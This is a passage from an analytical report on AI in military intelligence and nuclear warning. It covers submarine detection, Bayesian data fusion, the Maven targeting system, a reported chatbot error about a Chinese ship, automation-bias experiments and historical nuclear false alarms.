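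*China's test flight of a giant coil array* (Chen, 2026) describes a more active method that China has tested, in which a helicopter tows large coils and sends out a magnetic pulse. The pulse creates electric currents in metal and other conductors below, and a receiver picks up the weak magnetic field of these currents. The researchers were trying to keep the coils stable in flight for geological surveys. The test showed progress on this but gave no range for detecting a submarine. Seawater also conducts electricity, which makes a metal hull harder to pick out.

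A moving submarine pushes water aside and can set off waves between layers of different density. Radar satellites can detect very small changes in the roughness of the sea surface, so in principle they could detect a submarine's wake. But the effect at the surface is much weaker when the submarine goes deeper or slows down, and wind and ordinary waves produce similar patterns. No published trial establishes a dependable range for detecting a slow submarine at patrol depth this way. Lasers can find objects near the surface, but a submarine can usually dive below their reach. Satellites are much more useful for showing which submarines have left port.

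### Sea trials and simulations

The US Navy tested an AI sonar system in July 2026, during the RIMPAC exercise near Hawaii (Peck 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). Helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating sensors that radio back what their hydrophones pick up, and Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX program analysed the sound. When a crew heard a new sound, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the program and sent the update to the helicopter. The company says that retraining takes under five minutes and that a crew can now monitor eight sonobuoys at once, up from four. It has not said how many submarines the system found or missed, or how often it raised a false alarm.

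Britain is building a more permanent network called Atlantic Bastion. In its launch announcement of December 2025, the Royal Navy said that the government and industry had put £14 million into early development and that 26 firms had proposed sensors. The plan combines seabed sensors with underwater gliders and large drones, mainly along the routes between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Atlantic Bastion* (2025), algorithms will sort the data and send it to analysts at a naval operations centre.

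Contractors will own and run the first part, Atlantic Net, and sell the data to the navy as a service. Janes reported that five groups of companies were still competing for it in April 2026. That month the Royal Navy announced that smaller firms had successfully demonstrated uncrewed equipment. UK Defence Journal's *UK developing AI enabled sonar systems to monitor Atlantic* reports that Britain is also working with the United States and Australia on an algorithm for processing data on patrol aircraft.

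The first listening sensors were due in the water in 2026. Britain's naval chief, Gwyn Jenkins, explained the urgency by saying of Britain's advantage in the Atlantic, "We are holding on, but not by much" (UK Defence Journal, *Royal Navy set to debut autonomous ships and fighter drones*). The network is well placed to catch submarines on their way into the Atlantic, but a Russian missile submarine that stays in the Arctic would never pass it.

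A study by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute estimated that only one submarine in 20 would escape a search directed by an AI system. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* reports that the system combines data from sonobuoys, other underwater sensors and radar with the temperature and saltiness of the water, and directs the search as conditions change. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) points out that the estimate comes from computer simulations. A simulation can compare search tactics, but its result depends on what the programmers assumed about the submarine's noise, the sea and the sensors. If they assumed that sonobuoys could detect the submarine at 10 kilometres and the true range is 1 kilometre, the 95% success rate would not hold at sea.

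Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could make submarine hunts more successful but that a fully integrated system seemed an optimistic goal. There is also a reason to distrust Chinese announcements: Kirchberger (2023) writes in *China’s Submarine Industrial Base* that China routinely spreads disinformation about its progress in advanced weapons. China tested AI in deep-water trials in the Philippine Basin in 2026, but The Star's *China tests powerful AI that could one day be used on submarines* (2026) describes technology for possible use aboard submarines rather than for finding them.

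### Trailing a submarine and searching an ocean

Detection range matters differently for trailing a submarine than for searching for one. Submarines leave port through known channels, so a searcher can wait for them there. If a submarine then moves at 10 km/h and can go in any direction, the area it could be in grows to about 300 square kilometres after an hour, 180,000 after a day and 18 million after ten days.

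Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, argues that large numbers of autonomous drones could watch ports and narrow passages, and that people could use a sighting at a port to narrow the search. The idea is plausible because the drones don't need to search whole oceans, but they would still have to follow a submarine after finding it. In the example above, a follower relying on passive sonar would have to stay within a kilometre of the quietest submarine. Underwater gliders can stay out for months but move at less than walking pace, so they could not keep up. Faster drones use up their batteries quickly and would have to hand the target over to others. The submarine's owner can also sweep the waters outside its ports for sensors and send escorts to drive followers away.

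A line of sensors across a passage is easier to maintain than a trail on a submarine. The waters between Greenland, Iceland and Scotland are roughly 1,000 kilometres across in total. About 50 arrays with a range of 10 kilometres could cover that distance, as could about 500 with a range of 1 kilometre. Covering the almost 300 million square kilometres where US missile submarines can patrol would take about 950,000 arrays at the longer range or 95 million at the shorter one. If each array cost $100,000 to build, place and connect (again an invented figure), the ocean-wide network would cost about $95 billion at the longer range or $9.5 trillion at the shorter one.

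Some of those arrays could be mobile, which would reduce the number needed but leave each area unwatched some of the time. All of them would need power and a way to send back data. Radio hardly works under water, so a drone has to surface, use a cable or transmit slowly by sound.

### Will the oceans become transparent?

*Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 report from the Australian National University by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, tries to forecast whether missile submarines will still be able to hide in the 2050s. It considers progress in both hiding and many kinds of sensing, and predicts that by then better countermeasures will only reduce the chance of detection from "very likely" to "likely". Bradbury and colleagues expect that quieting, which made up for better sensors in the Cold War, will no longer do so.

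Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* examines quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and finds that only AI-enhanced passive sonar offers a real improvement, and a modest one. Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that are currently survivable. This assessment and the forecast for the 2050s can both be right because they cover different periods, but they give different weight to sensors that nobody has yet shown working at useful ranges. The near-term assessment has better evidence because it rests on existing technology, while the forecast depends on several advances that may not arrive.

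AI could bring some advances in submarine detection sooner by speeding up research. The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI could make it practical by the mid-2030s to build systems that locate submarines. The essay adds that most countries keep only part of their submarine force at sea in peacetime, so an attacker would have only a few to find. But it acknowledges that even very capable AI would have to wait for experiments. New sonar would need testing in many seas and seasons, against submarines whose owners are unlikely to cooperate.

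The hiding side can use the same technology. Kallenborn suggests underwater drones that imitate the sound of a nuclear submarine, and notes that Russia is reportedly developing one. With ten convincing decoys for each submarine, searchers would have to follow eleven contacts to be sure of following the real one. A decoy at sea has an advantage over a plywood launcher because a searcher who relies on passive sonar can only hear it. Active sonar could still expose a small drone by its weak echo.

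How much these defences help depends on the country. The size of the ocean protects American submarines. It protects Russian missile submarines less because, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, many of them stay in or near the Arctic, where the fleet and other defences guard them. Searchers there would have a smaller area to cover, but they would have to get their sensors in and keep them working.

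China's missile submarines are more vulnerable. According to DW, they have had to set out mainly from shallow waters around Hainan, where sensors can easily locate them, and must pass Taiwan and the nearby islands to reach the open Pacific. A few hundred good sensors in the right passages could put them at risk long before any country could afford to monitor a whole ocean.

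## Combining sources into an intelligence report

Analysts and software combine several kinds of intelligence into one estimate, a step called data fusion, so commanders rarely have to judge a single radar image or sonar contact by itself. Two weak clues can together make a strong case, but only if they are independent, and a fused report can hide that they came from the same source. Language models add another risk because they can produce false statements that look like ordinary analysis. CNN reported that such an error nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026.

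### How two clues combine

The standard method is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. If the probability that a launcher is present is p, the odds are p / (1 − p). Each new clue multiplies the odds by a number called the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(clue if a launcher is present) / P(clue if no launcher is present)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a particular valley contains a launcher, so the odds are 1 to 99. A radar detector raises an alert in 80% of valleys that contain a launcher and in 4% of those that don't. Its likelihood ratio is 80 / 4 = 20, so an alert raises the odds to 20 to 99, a probability of 17%.

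A radio receiver then picks up a kind of signal that missile crews use. It would pick up such a signal in 50% of valleys with a launcher and 2% of valleys without one, so the detection multiplies the odds of a launcher by 25. The odds rise to 500 to 99, a probability of 83%. Without the radar alert, the radio signal would have raised the probability only to 20%.

The absence of a signal is also evidence. If the receiver had been operating and picked up nothing, the ratio would have been 50 / 98, or about 0.5, and the probability would have fallen from 17% to 9%. A system that records only positive clues will therefore overestimate the chance of a launcher.

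### When two clues are really one

A second clue, like a second detector, counts in full only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose the second clue is a written report from another agency, whose author relied on the same radar alert. That report would be equally likely whether the alert was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the estimate.

Software that treats the report as new evidence with a ratio of 25 will still show 83%. Commanders who struck 100 such valleys would expect to hit launchers in 83 but would find them in only 17. A third agency repeating the same claim would raise the displayed figure above 99%.

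Partial overlap is probably more common. A civilian fuel convoy's tankers could trigger a false radar alert, and its radios could produce a false radio clue. If the radio clue turns up in 20% rather than 2% of the valleys where the radar alert was false, its ratio falls from 25 to 2.5.

| Second clue, after the radar alert | Correct likelihood ratio | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17% |
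| Independent radio signal | 25 | 83% |
| Radio signal that shares some causes of error with the radar | 2.5 | 34% |
| Report based on the same radar alert | 1 | 17% |

Analysts can guard against double counting by recording where each claim originally came from. This is harder in intelligence work because agencies often hide their sources, even from each other. Two reports may both cite "sensitive reporting", and a reader can't tell that they rely on the same intercept.

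The clues also have to refer to the same vehicle at the same time. A rough radio position may cover many lorries, and if the signal is an hour old, the radar may have detected a different vehicle.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir and used by US forces in Iran, is the best-known military program for data fusion. According to Klare, it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

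Besides displaying intelligence, Maven can list targets of a chosen kind, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. For each target it can suggest which unit is best placed to attack, from what direction and with which weapons. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Some of these functions came with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic that the developers combined with Maven in late 2024, according to Klare. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the government barred the company from military work and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

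An officer is still supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike, and a commander then selects the target and the attacking force on a screen. How well this review protects against error depends on what the officer can see. Opening the original image and checking its date adds an independent judgement, whereas an officer who sees only Maven's summary is mostly checking whether it looks reasonable.

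### What a target count leaves out

The White House said on 8 April that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. These included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The total averages about 342 a day, or one every four minutes.

The daily count of 342 measures speed. The attackers hit about 130 wrong targets if 99% were what they believed them to be, and about 650 if 95% were, but the count is the same in either case. A program can raise its count by becoming less accurate, since a lower alert threshold produces more targets and more false alarms.

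The total covers every target US forces struck, however they found it, so it also isn't a count of Maven's proposals. The White House maintained that all of them were legitimate military targets, but The New York Times and other news organisations documented wrecked civilian buildings.

The count does show how much work the reviewers had. If ten officers had each spent twelve hours a day checking targets, they would have had about 21 minutes for each target. Two officers would have had about four. These staffing figures are invented, but any programme that proposes targets faster without adding reviewers leaves less time for each check.

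In a proper accuracy test, experts would check random samples of both the program's proposals and the places it had passed over, without seeing its answers. In a rough comparison reported by Bloomberg in 2024, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, which fell below 30% in snow. The drop in snow is an example of the distribution shift that affects other detectors. But the figures are for recognising an object in an image, using software from before the Iran war, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the fused target lists that commanders used in 2026 were.

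### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. More than 170 people died, most of them children. US officials told The New York Times that an investigation, still under way, had found the United States responsible.

The most specific explanation comes from a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The school building had once been part of a military base. It became a school long before the war, but American intelligence maps did not show the change.

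It is not established whether AI contributed. Klare, summarising the assessment, writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list and that human supervision was inadequate. But in the same article he calls AI's role unclear, and officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. Both descriptions could be true. A program may have compiled the list from a record that people had failed to update, and a reviewer may then have missed the mistake.

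In September three senators asked for an investigation, citing public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated map data in the Minab strike (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). Their request does not confirm those reports. To settle the matter, investigators would need to find out who or what proposed the school as a target and which images the reviewers looked at.

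The outdated map is a serious problem for data fusion with or without AI. If a target list, a briefing and a strike plan all take a building's description from one database, they will agree even when the database is wrong. A recent photograph would have been independent evidence if someone had compared it with the map.

### The Soviet RYAN model

Intelligence services tried to combine thousands of indicators by computer long before modern machine learning. In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a model to warn when the United States might be tempted to launch a surprise nuclear attack. It became part of a larger effort, RYAN, named from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The fullest public description of the model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015.

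The model contained about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. It combined them into a score for Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. KGB specialists thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 but preferred the extra margin of 70. They regarded 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

The model measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack. The assumption that a sufficiently strong United States would be likely to strike came from its designers, who had drawn heavily on the Second World War, which began for the Soviet Union with a German surprise attack. Their own history also included a good counterexample, because the United States had not attacked in the late 1940s, when it had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had none.

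Fixing the American score at 100 also meant that American growth could lower the Soviet score. If American power by this measure grew by 10% and Soviet power stayed the same, a Soviet score of 45 would drop to about 41, just above the critical threshold. An American economic boom could therefore look like a growing danger of nuclear war, even with no change in missile or bomber deployments.

The Soviet services also ordered officers abroad to watch for signs that an attack was being prepared. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later described the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew in *KGB: The Inside Story* (1990). Officers were to look for lit windows and full car parks at government buildings at night, and for unusual blood drives. Many didn't believe an attack was coming, but they reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for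 them.

Bayes' rule shows how little such signs raise the probability of an attack. Suppose lights are on late at a ministry on 90% of the nights before an attack and on 60% of ordinary nights. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Ten independent signs of this quality would multiply the odds by about 58, raising a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 0.6%. But the signs are not independent, because a single budget crisis could keep the lights on in several ministries and fill their car parks.

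Dark windows would have been more informative, with a ratio of 10 / 40, or 0.25, so one missing sign should have outweighed three present ones. Officers who mainly reported the signs Moscow was looking for left out the strongest evidence that no attack was coming.

A modern neural network could learn its weights from examples, so experts would not have to choose them by hand. But nobody has examples of a nuclear power preparing a surprise nuclear attack on another. The developers would have to rely on simulations, conventional wars or their own judgement, and any errors in those sources would carry over into the network. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took RYAN's warnings.

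### What language models add

Much intelligence consists of text, such as intercepted messages, shipping documents and reports from other agencies. A language model can summarise thousands of pages, translate them and answer an analyst's questions about them. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a chatbot developed by the CIA. At that time it worked with unclassified material, wrote summaries with notes on their sources and let analysts ask follow-up questions.

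A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, given the text so far. Software picks one and repeats the process. For common facts, the likely continuation is usually the true one. For an obscure fact, the training text may contain too little for the model to distinguish the right answer from several plausible ones, but the model still produces a fluent sentence. Engineers call a false statement produced this way a hallucination.

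*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common ways of scoring models make hallucination worse. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, so the best strategy is always to guess. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and saying "I don't know" would be better.

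The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess in this way. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions that the model may decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are correct. If it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines the other 10, its rate is 75%, but only a third of its answers are wrong.

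The test is only a partial guide to intelligence work, where the analyst usually gives the model documents to read. Documents reduce the need to guess, but they allow other mistakes. Suppose a cargo list includes steel valves, and an old report mentions that the manufacturer once sold valves to a nuclear programme. A model might combine the two and state that the ship is carrying nuclear components, which does not follow even though both documents are accurate.

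Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, in effect told analysts to expect generative AI to make things up, comparing it to a "crazy, drunk friend" who can also be insightful. But people who later read the analysts' work may not know that generative AI was used.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

CNN published the most detailed known case on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article described an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and that identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

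An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch. The analyst entered it into a chatbot and asked about the cargo. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence from government databases and wrongly identified the material on board.

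CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told the network that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so a government system could also have made this kind of error.

The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that this format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Reformatting also removed the clearest sign that the claim came from a chatbot, though it added no evidence.

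The military then began planning to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board it, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation. They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off. The ship continued on its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

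The original report's claim about nuclear components depended on one step, the chatbot's interpretation of a manifest, public information and intercepts. A reader could have thought that several sources supported the report because the system had drawn on all three. If the chatbot misinterpreted them, the number of sources made no difference.

Few ships carry nuclear components, so the base-rate problem applies here too. Suppose a chatbot flags 90% of the ships that carry them and 1% of the rest. Even if analysts already had good reason to suspect a ship and put the chance that it carried such components at 1 in 100, an alert would raise that chance to only about 48%. That would justify checking the manifest urgently, but it would hardly justify an armed boarding without that check.

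The officials had time for that check because a cargo ship is slow and easy to follow. A missile launcher driving at 40 km/h could be up to 20 kilometres away by the end of a half-hour check, so the people hunting it would be under much more pressure to trust the report.

### How much of the ship story is confirmed

The account relies on sources CNN did not name. Four sources described the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said that aircraft were in the air. A single source said that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war".

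The second statement is a judgement about what China would have done. A boarding would very likely have caused a diplomatic crisis, but a war would have required further decisions by both governments. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell how the chatbot went wrong or how far its answer was from the truth.

No official has publicly confirmed the account. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP article in The Straits Times, reports that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Several sources with matching details make the account more credible than a single source would, but only if they learned of the incident separately. Readers cannot check that, and analysts face the same difficulty with anonymous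 reporting.

Within days, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate both the ship case and the Minab strike. They also asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in a letter to give investigators unrestricted access. All three senators are senior Democrats on committees that oversee intelligence or defence, but IANS reported that their statement contained no further operational details and did not independently establish what had happened. In the letter, they referred to "potential AI-hallucination", which is more cautious than what CNN's sources said.

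The senators also wanted to know whether the military had kept other serious failures secret. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before but gave no public count. Without the number of AI-assisted reports and of the errors in them, outsiders cannot calculate an error rate or tell whether analysts make more mistakes with chatbots than without them.

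According to the sources, a specific weakness is that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. Schuler points out that the Pentagon's principles require its AI to be traceable and reliable. But in January Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up adoption and remove bureaucratic barriers. A rule that every report must mark AI-generated claims and link them to the original documents would slow analysts down a little. In the ship case, it would have let the first reader compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest before any aircraft took off.

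## Automation bias and human control in nuclear decisions

Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship because someone finally checked the report. People often skip that check when a machine is usually right. Duty officers checked the warnings during the nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, when they had a few minutes to do so and some evidence that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Governments have since promised to keep a human in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but most of these promises do not cover the evidence that person will see.

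### Trusting a machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong alert although better evidence is within reach, as when an analyst reports a fuel tanker as a missile launcher without opening the image. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when an analyst looks only at flagged images and misses a real launcher in another.

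Psychologists first studied the problem in airliners. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in scenarios where the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who felt personally responsible double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

Busy people tend to drop checks first, because a check usually changes nothing. Suppose an aid is right 99% of the time and each check takes two minutes. An operator would spend an average of 200 minutes on checks for every error found, and few operators have that time in a crisis. A good record also makes checking seem pointless. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when an aid was always highly accurate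 than when its accuracy varied. Users of a better detector may therefore be less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

### Experiments with students and doctors

In the late 1990s, Skitka reported in *Automation* on a NASA-funded experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when they passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges were always accurate.

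The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, or almost two-thirds of the time. The aid still improved their overall score, from 84 correct responses to 89. In most jobs that improvement would justify these errors, but in nuclear warning a single failure could outweigh years of slightly better performance.

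Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more errors of both kinds. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs did no better. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not help, and neither did telling students that they had to verify. Training that explained the two errors reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of missed events.

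The participants were students doing a short task with nothing at stake, so the percentages do not carry over to trained officers. The result for pairs is still worrying, because armed forces require two officers to act together to launch a missile. That rule stops one person from acting alone, but it offers less protection when both officers see the same false information.

Medical studies have tested professionals for automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

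| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group did badly when the advice was wrong. Officers on nuclear warning duty may have less relevant experience than any of these radiologists, who have seen many real tumours, because no officer has ever seen a real nuclear missile attack.

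Prescribing software leads people to make both kinds of error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts reduced participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software.

Language models also seem to cause automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed this bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing users the reasons for an answer doesn't reliably reduce the bias and can even increase trust in wrong recommendations.

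### Experiments with a military task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion from what they were told was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

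Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds that included a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are small, however, and the rates measure reliance on advice rather than error, since a changed answer could be right or wrong. The finding may apply better to political leaders, who could first use such a system in a crisis, than to crews who train with one.

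In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%. Among trials with wrong advice, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

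The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for this difference, but the two surveys were three years apart, and many people first used AI chatbots in that time. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which a warning officer usually can't do because the machine's alert comes first.

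Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The adviser was wrong equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' greater willingness to follow a "tested" adviser as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were accurate. A procurement office that oversold a system could therefore create misplaced trust even among careful users.

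Evidence from more senior officers is mostly about attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions, but did not test whether they would catch its errors.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also ignore a machine when it is right, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

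In the West Point study, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. Both figures are probably too high. The study counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer, and the number of trials suggests that it included cases where the AI agreed with a participant's first answer. A participant who was right at first and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

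*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%, so they rejected 28% of the good advice and followed 61% of the bad. Even if every justified override led to a correct answer, they would have been right in only 64% of trials, fewer than if they had always accepted the advice. Changing how the AI presented its advice affected how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

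Simply telling officers to be more sceptical may therefore lead them to dismiss real warnings instead of believing false ones. These errors are not equally serious. Believing a false alarm could start a nuclear war by mistake, whereas a country that dismissed a real warning could lose its silos and bombers but still retaliate with its missile submarines at sea. The more secure a country's second strike, the less it risks by doubting a warning.

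### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because units used the automatic settings by default.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path met the software's broad criteria for such missiles. The crew checked for the coded radio reply that friendly aircraft send automatically but got none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They could not compare their screen with the wider air picture because their communications equipment had not yet arrived. They had about a minute to decide,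 believed they were under attack and fired.

A British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April a Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to readiness, apparently as a precaution, but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

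The low base rate of real missiles made such accidents likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real targets. The imbalance is far greater in nuclear warning, because there have been many false alarms and no real attacks.

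### Three nuclear false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon, its backup command post and the headquarters of the US bomber and missile force. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, and none of them had detected a launch. They established within minutes that the alarm was false, but by then fighters had taken off and the president's emergency command aircraft was in the air without the president. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning computer. All four command centres received their information from that computer, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack.

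Early on 3 June 1980, screens at the bomber headquarters showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and soon afterwards 220. Crews ran to their bombers and started the engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, different command posts had different numbers, and the warning sensors had detected nothing, so officers called off the alert. The false alarm recurred three days later, and engineers traced the fault to a computer chip that cost 46 cents. The equipment constantly sent test messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

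The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, a few weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more, and its computer rated the warning highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning centre near Moscow, had the satellite's optical images checked by specialists, who saw no missile. Ground radars could not yet have detected one. Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors before he could be sure, and the radars later confirmed that no missiles were coming. Investigators concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

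Petrov later said that he had distrusted the new system and doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. Bayes' rule supports this reasoning. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, and the system gives a warning in 99% of attacks and on 1 in 1,000 nights without one. A warning then raises the probability of an attack to about 1%. If only 1% of surprise attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of false alarms would show so few, the probability falls to about 0.02%. The satellite's computer had no data on how nuclear wars begin, so a person had to judge how likely an attack was to start with five missiles.

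Most of what is known about that night comes from Petrov's later interviews. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have stopped the error.

In all three cases, people had evidence which the faulty system had not processed. The first Patriot crew had no such evidence and only a minute to look for it. The three cases don't show that officers will always catch a false alarm. Two of them happened outside any acute crisis, when an attack seemed unlikely, and officers would more easily believe the same screens in the middle of a war.

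### Why two kinds of sensor should agree

The US requires warning of an attack to come from both satellites and radars, a rule strategists call dual phenomenology. The rule works because the two kinds of sensors tend to fail for different reasons. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm in an infrared satellite but doesn't affect radar. In 1960 a US radar in Greenland reported echoes from the rising Moon as missiles, but those echoes would not have triggered a heat sensor.

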